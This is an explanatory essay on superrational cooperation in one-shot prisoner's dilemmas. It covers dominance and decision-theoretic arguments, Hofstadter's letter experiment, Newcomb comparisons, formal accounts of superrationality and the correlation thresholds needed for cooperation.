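# Superrational cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and whether it survives selection

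## What is the dilemma, and what kind of agents face it?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the players meet only once, the game is called a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, each should defect. Some philosophers and decision theorists disagree, at least for players who reason alike. They argue that such players will make the same choice, so each should make the choice that is better when both make it. A further question is whether agents that cooperate for this reason would last in a population where agents that do well leave more copies of themselves.

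Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

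### The payoffs

Numbers make the structure easier to see. In the table below, your payoff comes first in each cell and the other player's comes second.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (5, for defecting on a cooperator), R for reward (3, for mutual cooperation), P for punishment (1, for mutual defection) and S for sucker (0, for cooperating with a defector). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma, but these are common in the literature. The political scientist Axelrod uses them as dollar amounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, as does the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) in *Metamagical Themas*.

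If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore "strictly dominates" cooperation, which means that it gives you a higher payoff whatever the other player does. You can work this out from your own payoffs, without knowing the other player's payoffs or whether the other player is rational.

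The other player can reason through the same two cases, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Both regret the pair of moves, which neither controls, but neither can point to a mistake of their own, because switching to cooperation alone would have lowered their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own move.

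The payoffs have to measure what the players really want, all things considered. Dollars and years in prison are poor measures of this, because most people care at least a little about the other player. Suppose the table's numbers are dollars, and you value each dollar that goes to the other player at a fraction *w* of a dollar of your own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to you and defecting is worth 5, so you prefer to cooperate once *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so you prefer to cooperate once *w* is above one quarter. Two people who both care that much about each other may face the dollar amounts in the table without facing a prisoner's dilemma.

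*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example designed to exclude sympathy between the players. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and to produce the only cure, humanity must work with an alien agent that wants nothing but paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion lives and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one paperclip. If humanity defects alone, it saves three billion people and the alien gets nothing. If the alien defects alone, it gets three paperclips and no one is saved. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. Most readers will feel no need to be fair to the alien, and defecting while it cooperates may even seem the decent thing to do. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A commenter who teaches game theory replied that textbooks already define payoffs to include any concern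 for the other player. That is correct, but the definition is easy to forget when the example is about money. It matters a good deal here because superrational cooperation is meant to work between agents that care nothing for each other.

### Why repetition, reputation and contracts are no help

Much of the best-known work on cooperation concerns players who meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*, and that the other player follows the GRIM rule, which is to cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*). If you defect from the start, you get 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating does at least as well when *p* is at least one half. Axelrod calls this influence of future rounds the shadow of the future. The one-shot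 game removes this reason to cooperate, because *p* is zero and you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting.

A fixed number of rounds does not obviously help either. If both players know that round 100 is the last, round 100 is a one-shot game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In long games of known length, however, real people tend to cooperate until near the end, and theorists have shown that a small doubt about whether the other player reasons this strictly can make early cooperation rational. All of these results depend on later rounds in which a player can reward or punish earlier moves.

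Reputation works similarly, except that third parties do the rewarding and punishing. If people who hear of your defection later treat you worse, and you lose more from this than the 2 points you gained, you would have done better to cooperate. An enforceable contract changes the payoffs directly. With a fine of 3 for every defection, defecting on a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5 and defecting on a defector earns −2 instead of 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant move. Someone has to detect the defection and collect the fine, though, since a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs.

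Letting one player see the other's move first is not enough either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would gain by helping each other, but once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no further reason to help his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and offers no help, so both lose their harvests.

Hofstadter ruled out all of these routes when he put the game to twenty friends in 1983. He asked them to answer the day his letter arrived and not to contact anyone who might be taking part, and he told them not to count on sharing the winnings afterwards. He wrote that the lessons of the repeated game did not apply, because nobody could learn over time how the others tended to play. Any case for cooperation in the one-shot game has to rest on something that is true when the players choose.

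### Causal, evidential and superrational choice

One possible reason to cooperate is that the players are similar. If the other player thinks very much as you do, your own choice is evidence about theirs. Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence should affect what you choose.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Evidential decision theory ranks them by how good one expects the world to be, given that one performs them. The two usually agree, because acts are normally evidence of what they cause. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not influence. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

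Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate, and *b* the probability that they cooperate given that you defect. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 5*b* + 1(1 − *b*), or 1 + 4*b*. If the other player is an exact replica of you, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates.

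A causal decision theorist objects that you are in separate rooms and your move cannot affect your replica's. On this view, the relevant probability is the chance *q* that the other player cooperates, which is the same whichever move you make. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is better by 1 + *q*, however likely the other player is to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about what the twin will do but does not cause it. Defenders of the evidential rule can answer that agents who follow it with their replicas get 3 while causal reasoners get 1. Decades of argument have not settled the matter.

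A superrational agent, in Hofstadter's sense, maximises its own payoff assuming that equally rational agents facing the same problem will make the same choice. Such an agent may be entirely selfish.

### Agents without an authority, without much time, and with copies

Whether this sort of reasoning could last depends on who is doing it, and three features of the agents matter here.

The agents are decentralised, meaning that each decides for itself and no authority coordinates them or enforces their agreements. Axelrod studied the same condition, asking how cooperation could emerge among egoists "without central authority". His examples include nations that keep up trade barriers against each other. Decentralised agents can still cooperate. On the western front in the First World War, soldiers on both sides often defied their high commands by not shelling the roads that carried the enemy's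 rations. But the same small units faced each other for long periods, so either side could retaliate. Decentralised agents in a one-shot game have neither a central authority nor a chance to retaliate.

The agents are also short of time, so they have to act before they can finish thinking about the problem or find out much about the other player. This probably weakens the case for cooperation more than the case for defection, because the superrational argument requires a belief about how the other player reasons, and a hurried agent may have little to base one on. The dominance argument for defection takes only two comparisons and no information about the other player.

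Finally, the agents replicate, and those that do well leave more copies than the others. A strategy can spread without anyone understanding why it succeeds. Axelrod notes that this can happen through blind selection or through imitation of successful players. Biologists and game theorists track how the population changes with an equation called the replicator dynamics.

### What an agent wants and what it leaves behind

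When agents replicate, the numbers in a payoff table can represent either how much an agent wants each outcome or its fitness in that outcome, which is the expected number of copies or offspring it leaves. Simple models often use one set of numbers for both, which makes it easy to forget that preference and fitness can differ.

An act can give an agent what it wants while lowering its fitness, or the reverse. The payoffs in the table can be read as numbers of copies. An agent that cares about the other player's copies exactly as much as its own prefers to cooperate against a defector, because cooperating produces five copies in total and defecting produces only two. It gets what it wants but leaves no copies of its own. Against a cooperator, it also prefers to cooperate, for a total of six. If it defected by mistake, it would leave five copies of its own instead of three, but it would regret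 this because the total would fall to five.

So cooperating could be rational for an agent, given what it wants, even if selection removes agents of its type. But selection also shapes what agents want. Yudkowsky attributes the human sense of fairness and sympathy to ancestors who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He doesn't argue for this, but it is a plausible example of how a want could spread because it helped agents in repeated games, and then still influence them in a single encounter with a stranger, where it may hurt them.

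### How a cooperative override might disappear

A desire of this kind can act as a cooperative override, a built-in mechanism that makes an agent cooperate when it would defect if it calculated only its own gain. Love may be an example of such an override.

Causal decision theorists can accept that having an override is sometimes a good thing. Many already take a similar view of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave an open box holding a thousand dollars. They hold that you should take both boxes, since the prediction is already made, but grant that it would have been rational to cultivate a disposition to take only the closed one. An override might similarly benefit its owner in the prisoner's dilemma, provided other agents can detect it and respond by cooperating. If they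 can't, it only makes its owner cooperate with everyone, including defectors.

An override could vanish from a population in two ways. The first is exploitation. When a defector meets an agent with the override, the defector gets 5 and the agent gets 0. A mimic, an agent that shows the signs of a cooperator and then defects, can do the same even where agents choose their partners carefully. If this happens often enough, agents with the override leave fewer copies and the override dies out. Cooperation then dies out too, unless something else sustains it.

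An override could also become unnecessary, because a mechanism that forces agents to cooperate changes nothing in encounters where superrational reasoning already leads them to cooperate. If building or running the override uses any resources, agents without it will leave slightly more copies. Otherwise, selection in these games does nothing to preserve it, and random changes can wear it away. It might also never arise. Players without the override would still get 3 each here, so the absence of anything like love in a population would not by itself tell an observer whether its members cooperate.

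A superrational agent that mistakes a defector for an equal gets 0, just as an agent with an override does. Reasoning can therefore replace the override for long only if such mistakes are rare enough or minor enough for the reasoners to survive them.

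## Why would a superrational agent cooperate?

A superrational agent cooperates because it expects everyone who reasons well to reach the same conclusion. If two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country divide 507 by 13 correctly, both get 39 without knowing what the other wrote. Hofstadter thinks a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between ideal reasoners works the same way. His argument has four steps.

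1. The players face the same problem with the same payoffs, and nothing but reasoning decides what they do.
2. If reasoning leads one of them to a move, it leads all of them to that move.
3. Only two outcomes are therefore possible. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
4. Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so a player who wants the higher payoff cooperates.

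The players have to know a good deal about each other, though they don't have to like each other or communicate. Each has to rely on the other to be rational, and to rely on them in the same way, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls only such reasoners "superrational". He thinks they can skip the endless chain because, once they see that their situation is symmetric, they know that they will all reason to the same conclusion.

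He also considers leaving the choice to a die. Suppose each player rolls their own die and cooperates with the same probability *p*. Each then expects 3*p*² from mutual cooperation, 5*p*(1 − *p*) from defecting on a cooperator and (1 − *p*)² from mutual defection, for a total of 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This total rises steadily from 1 at *p* = 0 to 3 at *p* = 1, so the players do best by cooperating for certain.

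That result depends on the payoffs. If T is 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the total becomes 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at *p* = 2/3, where each player expects about 3.67. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but superrational players would defect with probability 1/3, because a defector and a cooperator now get 10 between them and two cooperators get only 6. Cooperating with certainty is best for superrational players only when T + S is no more than 2R.

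### The letter to twenty friends

In 1983, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends to test whether bright people would find this argument for themselves. Each had to reply with C or D, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American*, which published his column, put up the money. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all twenty defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter told them to get as much money as they could for themselves and not to worry about finishing ahead of anyone. He expected most of them to cooperate.

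Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Most of the defectors he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons, knowing only that button D pays more than button C. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner said the problem reminded him of Newcomb's paradox and defected with a sigh. Axelrod, whose work explains cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

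The cooperators did not give Hofstadter's argument either. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that they had reached the right answer for the wrong reasons.

Scott Buresh came closest to the superrational argument. He assumed that the others thought much as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting in such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He used his own thinking as evidence about everyone else's until the last step, where he treated his choice as unconnected to theirs.

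Hofstadter's twenty friends were a small and unusual sample, and he later wished he had stressed in the letter that every recipient was highly rational. The replies are weak evidence about whether the argument is valid, but they show that a recipient could not safely assume the others would follow it. Given how the others chose, any of the six cooperators would have got $39 instead of $15 by defecting.

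Hofstadter's readers did no better in a lottery he ran in the same column. The prize was a million dollars divided by the number of entries, and anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. If they had been superrational, each would have rolled the equivalent of a 6,667-sided die and sent a single entry only if one particular face came up, so he would have received one or two cards. He received more than 2,000. Fourteen people asked for a googolplex of entries, which reduced the prize to nothing.

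### What if the others have already chosen?

Policansky and Nagel raised the serious objection that your choice can't affect the other players' choices, and that whatever those are, you get more by defecting. Hofstadter had anticipated this. In a postscript to the letter, he asked his friends to imagine that everyone else had answered a week earlier, and in the column he imagines the other players' envelopes lying on the table in front of you. Nothing you write now can change what is inside them, so there seems to be no reason not to defect.

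He replies that this thought is itself a piece of reasoning, so if it persuades you, it has already persuaded the others. He compares this to correcting an arithmetic mistake. Suppose you write 49 as the answer to 507 divided by 13, then notice the mistake just before sealing your envelope and change it to 39. You now expect the other envelopes to contain 39 as well, although their contents haven't changed. Similarly, if you become convinced that you should defect, you should expect to find D in the other envelopes.

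This removes any suggestion of telepathy, but it doesn't refute the dominance argument. A causal decision theorist can accept everything Hofstadter says about the envelopes and still point out that D pays more whatever they contain. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that defecting was correct even against his own clone.

The dominance argument assumes that the other player's move would stay the same if you changed yours, which the payoff table doesn't establish. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Ghislain Fourny, 2017) discusses a weaker test by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass that doesn't need this assumption. Under this test, you reject a move only if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other move. The best payoff for cooperating is 3 and the worst for defecting is 1, so you can't reject cooperation.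 You can't reject defection either, since its best payoff is 5 and the worst for cooperating is 0. So if you don't know how the other player's move is connected to yours, you can't choose between the two moves from the table alone.

### Is the prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Like Gardner, the philosopher David Lewis saw a connection to Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

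A prisoner's dilemma can be set up to resemble Newcomb's problem. Suppose each player can take or leave $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other player leaves theirs. You get $1,001,000 if only you take the $1,000, $1,000,000 if you both leave it, $1,000 if you both take it, and nothing if only you leave it. Leaving the money is cooperating. As in Newcomb's problem, taking the $1,000 adds that amount to your total whether or not you get the million, but here the million depends on the other player's move instead of a prediction.

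The arguments carry over too. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, leaving the thousand is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking it is worth $1,000 more, so under causal decision theory you should take it. If the other player's move always matches yours, the choice under evidential decision theory is between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so you should leave the thousand. Lewis favoured taking the thousand. He called defecting "ratting", and said he chose the word because he considered defecting rational.

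Other philosophers think Lewis overstated the likeness. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the identity altogether. At least one difference is clear: Newcomb's problem usually includes a reliable predictor, while the rules of the prisoner's dilemma don't say that the other player resembles you. Lewis's claim is therefore most plausible for players who know that they think alike, as superrational agents do.

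One can accept the comparison and still reject Lewis's conclusion. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) uses some of Lewis's points to argue against him. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which you have an exact double. If you want a bird killed in the other half, you need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird in yours, because your double is bound to do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for ensuring that something happens.

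A causal decision theorist can answer that you and your double both throw because you began in the same state, and that your throw has no effect on your double's. Leslie could agree. They would describe every stone and bird identically but still disagree about whether guaranteeing an event you don't cause gives you a reason to act, so more information about the doubles wouldn't settle the disagreement.

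### Does the argument assume its own conclusion?

The other main objection is that Hofstadter's argument is circular. Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues that the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma is enough to make two payoff-maximising players behave alike, without any supernatural predictor. But two players who both defect also behave alike. If the dominance argument is correct, then defection is rational, all ideal reasoners defect, and the first three steps of Hofstadter's argument are still true.

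The justification for cooperation therefore has to come from the fourth step, which has no counterpart in arithmetic. A schoolgirl doing a division can't argue that the answer must be 49 because everyone will get the same answer and 49 would be nicer than 39. Hofstadter argues rather like this when he compares a world of cooperators with a world of defectors and concludes that reason dictates the better one.

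The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, makes a similar complaint about what he calls the mirror principle, which says that people in the same decision situation act the same way. He agrees that players who accept it should cooperate. But he thinks the argument is too quick, because it includes no theory of rationality that implies cooperation, and so can't rule out that it is rational for both players to defect. Hofstadter himself called his solution a "benign circle of logic", and later wondered whether his faith in it was like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which you can consistently call true or false.

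An evidential decision theorist can avoid the circle because she doesn't need to know in advance which move is rational. She only needs to believe that the other player will probably cooperate if she cooperates and probably defect if she defects. Evidence that the two players reason alike can support both beliefs before either has decided. She then compares a likely payoff of 3 for cooperating with a likely payoff of 1 for defecting, and cooperates. This argument relies on the evidential rule for ranking acts, which causal decision theorists reject.

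Another difficulty is that the connection between the players has to hold even for a move that neither will ever make. Suppose Hofstadter is right and every superrational agent cooperates. If one of them did defect, it would turn out not to be superrational, and its choice would be poor evidence about agents that are. They would still cooperate, and the defector would get 5. It isn't obvious what would make the connection hold in that case.

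### Why a superrational agent defects against other kinds of player

If the other player's reasoning is unrelated to yours, your choice is no evidence about theirs, and you should defect under both the evidential and causal rules.

A superrational agent cooperates only if the other player is cooperating for the same reason. Playing only against Morgan, who let a coin decide, it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Against Dennett, who cooperated because it felt better, it would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. It would defect against Dennett because he would cooperate whatever it did.

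Hofstadter builds this condition into his definition of Type I societies, whose members believe in one-shot cooperation only with members of Type I societies, including their own. He admits that the definition is circular but denies that it is empty. Members of these societies defect against everyone else, however kind the other player is.

The players must also be confident in each other, and another of Hofstadter's examples shows how quickly that confidence can collapse. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone does, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that you should hold back. The mathematician Robert Wolf, who invented the game, said he would press even if the other players were all logicians.

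In Wolf's game, you have no reason to press if you are sure that the others won't. But if the other nineteen players decide independently, holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to hold back. Suppose that you hesitate slightly and assume that everyone else thinks as you do. You conclude that the others are hesitating too, which gives you a stronger reason to press, and you can expect them to notice that as well. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". Using your own thoughts to predict other people's can therefore spread distrust as easily as trust, and he suspects that clever players would fall into this doubt faster than slow ones.

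### Four formal accounts

Several researchers have tried to state this kind of reasoning precisely enough to apply it to any game. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, formalise Hofstadter's idea directly. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, replaces the appeal to symmetry with an assumption about prediction. Roemer (2015), in *Kantian optimization*, asks what each player would want everyone to do. Spohn lets the players' moves depend on each other to any degree. The table compares their answers for the prisoner's dilemma with the Nash equilibrium.

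| Account | What a player holds fixed when considering another move | Does mutual cooperation follow? | How it departs from Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The other player's move | No, both defect | |
| Tohmé and Viglizzo | That everyone makes the same move | Yes | It compares only outcomes in which the moves match |
| Fourny | That both players would still be rational and predict each other correctly | Yes, as the only outcome left | The other player's move can change with yours |
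| Roemer | That everyone would change their move in the same way | Yes | It considers joint changes instead of individual ones |
| Spohn | The probability of each move by the other player, given each move of your own | It is allowed, but so is mutual defection | It keeps every Nash equilibrium and adds others |

Tohmé and Viglizzo call an action superrationally justifiable if every player does at least as well when everyone takes it as when everyone takes any other single action. They apply this to the payoffs used here, where everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, so only cooperation qualifies. In a symmetric game at least one action always qualifies, because players who make the same move get the same payoff, so the shared move that is best for one player is best for all of them.

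If the game isn't symmetric, there may be no such action. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. The first does best if both go to the boxing and the second does best if both go to the ballet, so neither choice is best for both. Randomising doesn't help them. (In checking this, Tohmé and Viglizzo give the probabilities that minimise each player's payoff as the ones that maximise it, but their conclusion is still correct.)

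A superrational agent does better than a Nash player in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every symmetric game. Suppose that two players each get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. The Nash equilibria in which they choose differently give each of them 1. Superrational players can't plan to choose differently, so the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives them an average of one half.

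Since this definition includes the matching of moves, it can't answer the charge of circularity. Tohmé and Viglizzo then ask what the players would have to believe. They describe each player by a "type", which sums up what that player believes about the others' actions and beliefs. Fourny reads Tohmé and Viglizzo's superrational types as an evidential account, in which a player takes its own type and action to be perfectly correlated with those of the others.

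**Perfect prediction.** Fourny assumes that, in every possible world, both players are rational and each knows what the other will do. These assumptions also cover the moves that the players don't make. If you had defected, the other player would have foreseen it and responded rationally.

With the payoffs used here, the argument takes two rounds of elimination. You can guarantee yourself 1 by defecting, so you would never knowingly accept 0, and neither would the other player. That eliminates both outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. In the second round, cooperating guarantees you 3, because the only outcome left in which you cooperate is mutual cooperation. You would no longer knowingly accept 1, which eliminates mutual defection too.

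This argument applies even if the players have different moves or payoffs. In Fourny's example below, one player chooses a row and gets the first number, and the other chooses a column and gets the second.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is best for the row player whatever the column player does, and Right is the best reply to it, so the Nash equilibrium gives them 5 and 6. In Fourny's procedure, the row player can guarantee 5 and the column player can guarantee 3, which leaves only the outcomes with payoffs (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). The row player can then guarantee 6 by choosing Top, and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing Left. Only (6, 8) survives, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium. Hofstadter's original argument wouldn't have helped,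 because the players have no "same move" to make.

Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, and that if one does, no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. The proof assumes that the players don't randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Sometimes no outcome survives, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose each gets 0 if both go straight and 2 if both swerve, and that if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Superrational drivers both swerve. Under Fourny's assumptions, the first round eliminates the crash, so each driver can then count on 3 by going straight. No outcome gives both of them 3, so the second round eliminates every remaining outcome. Fourny reports that about 9 million of 12 million three-by-three games had a surviving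 outcome.

Fourny argues that this is a third kind of decision theory. Like causal decision theory, it considers what would have happened if you had acted otherwise, but it drops the assumption that a prediction would have been the same whatever you did. It therefore covers the case where a superrational agent considers defecting, because it assumes that the connection between the players would still hold. That assumption is very strong. Fourny points out that the players need only believe it for the argument to guide their choices, but a player who believes it wrongly can still cooperate with a defector and get 0.

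**Kantian equilibrium.** In the simplest version of Roemer's account, each player asks which move they would like everyone to make. In the prisoner's dilemma, that move is to cooperate. Roemer gives his cooperators ordinary preferences and distinguishes their behaviour from altruism. They differ from Nash players in how they optimise. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) treats "Kantian" and "Hofstadter" as two names for the same equilibrium, which researchers reached separately through superrationality, Kantian optimisation and theories of team reasoning.

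Roemer (2018) defines a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium for games between unequal players. Each player's strategy is a number, such as hours worked or fish caught, and the players are in equilibrium if none of them would want to multiply everyone's number by the same factor. Someone who works ten hours and is considering eight asks how they would fare if everybody cut their hours by a fifth, whereas a Nash player asks how they would fare if only they worked less. Roemer proves that in games where more effort by others always helps you, or always hurts you, Kantian equilibria are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This result requires players to contribute something. If everyone contributes zero, multiplying by any factor still gives zero, so the players are in equilibrium without cooperating.

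An efficient outcome can still leave some players worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. Grillo (2026) proposes a related theory that guarantees everyone a gain, and says other theories of this family don't. None of this explains why a selfish player would optimise in the Kantian way. If you know the other player is a Kantian and you hold their move fixed, you can get 5 by defecting.

**Dependency equilibria.** Spohn starts with a joint probability for every pair of moves. These give the probability that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate, and given that you defect. The players are in a dependency equilibrium if every move that either player might make has the highest expected payoff for that player under these conditional probabilities.

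Suppose that both players cooperate with probability 2/7, both defect with probability 3/7, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/7. If you cooperate, the other player cooperates two times in three, so your expected payoff is 2. If you defect, they cooperate one time in four, and your expected payoff is also 2. Neither move is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. A Nash player would look only at the other player's overall chance of cooperating, which is 3/7, and would defect.

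Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium. If a player is certain to cooperate, however, the probability that the other player cooperates given that the first defects is undefined. Spohn therefore gives each player a tiny chance of defecting and lets that chance shrink towards zero. If the rare defector nearly always meets another defector, defecting yields about 1 and cooperating about 3. But the same method allows a rare defector who nearly always meets a cooperator, in which case cooperation wouldn't be an equilibrium. Cooperation still qualifies because Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable pattern exists.

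Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. No other dependency equilibrium of the dilemma is better for either player than mutual cooperation, but the players can't infer from this alone which equilibrium they are in. Spohn's definition shows only that cooperation is a rational possibility, which is what he set out to show.

Spohn first thought of the idea 24 years before publishing it, but put it aside as doubtful because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. He answers that the two choices could have a common cause. Something may have produced both players' beliefs and desires, which in turn produce their moves, so neither move needs to affect the other. He offers this only as a sketch, and says the players are free to break the connection, in which case they defect. A causal decision theorist will ask why they shouldn't, since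 a player who breaks the connection while the other keeps to it gets 5. Spohn's common cause doesn't explain why a player would give that up.

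## How similar must the players be, and do higher stakes matter?

A superrational agent cooperates with an exact replica and defects against someone who decides by flipping a coin. Most other players reason only partly as the agent does, or the agent can't tell whether they do. If the agent follows evidential decision theory, the payoffs determine exactly how strongly the two players' choices must be correlated for it to cooperate.

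The decision correlation measures the connection. It is the probability that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate, minus the probability that they cooperate given that you defect (*a* − *b* in the earlier notation). It is 1 for a replica and 0 for a player whose reasoning is unrelated to yours.

### The least correlation that justifies cooperating

Buhler derives the threshold in an appendix to an essay on superrational cooperation. Alice follows evidential decision theory and thinks there is a probability *c* that her decision and Bob's are "entangled", meaning that they are bound to match. If they aren't entangled, she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *g*, whatever she does.

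Suppose Alice thinks she and Bob are entangled with probability *c*, and that if they aren't, he cooperates with probability *g*. If she cooperates, the probability that he does too is *a* = *c* + *g*(1 − *c*). If she defects, he can cooperate only if they aren't entangled, so the probability is *b* = *g*(1 − *c*). Her decision correlation, *a* − *b*, therefore equals *c*, her probability of entanglement. Being 40 per cent sure of a perfect connection has the same effect on her choice as being certain of a partial connection of 0.4.

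Cooperating is worth R*a* + S(1 − *a*) to Alice, and defecting is worth T*b* + P(1 − *b*). After some rearranging, she should cooperate if

*c* > [(P − S) + *g*(T − P − R + S)] / [(R − S) + *g*(T − P − R + S)]

The top of the fraction is what Alice can expect to lose by cooperating with an unconnected player. She loses P − S if that player defects and T − R if that player cooperates, and *g* sets the weight on each. The bottom is what she gains when the other player cooperates instead of defecting, which is R − S if she cooperates and T − P if she defects, with the same weights. So the correlation has to be greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit of receiving cooperation. (A similar ratio matters for selection, with assortment in place of belief.)

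If the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, then T − P − R + S is zero, so *g* disappears from the formula and Alice should cooperate if her correlation is above 1/3. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (1 + *g*)/(3 + *g*). The threshold is then 1/3 if unconnected players always defect, 3/7 if half of them cooperate, and 1/2 if they all do.

The difference arises because the first game is a simple exchange of favours. Each player starts with 1, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 3. Cooperating means giving up the same amount whatever the other player does, so Alice doesn't need to know how unconnected players behave. When T is 5, she gives up 1 by cooperating with a defector but 2 by cooperating with a cooperator, so the more cooperation she expects from unconnected players, the more correlation she needs. Game theorists call payoffs like those in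 the first game additively decomposable, because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's.

The *Appendix* proves that *g* never matters when the payoffs are additively decomposable, but leaves open whether it always matters when they aren't. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma it does, because the threshold rises with *g* if T − R is greater than P − S and falls if T − R is smaller.

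These thresholds are quite hard to meet. Suppose you think the other player will make the same move as you with probability *p*, whichever move you make. The correlation is then 2*p* − 1. With the usual payoffs, you should cooperate only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so a player who matches your choice two times in three is not similar enough.

### What would make two decisions match?

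Even if both players follow evidential decision theory, mutual cooperation also requires that they form their beliefs in similar ways and have seen similar evidence about each other. Otherwise, one might believe that their decisions are entangled while the other doesn't. The first would then cooperate, the second would defect, and the first would get 0. Nor can either player be free to change how it forms beliefs while the other stays the same, because it could then reason its way to defecting against a player who still cooperates.

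Each of these requirements lowers the probability of a match. You might give compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and similar evidence an 80 per cent chance each, assuming in each case that the other two hold. Your probability of entanglement is then about 51 per cent, just above the highest threshold for the usual payoffs. At 70 per cent each, it is about 34 per cent, barely above the lowest threshold.

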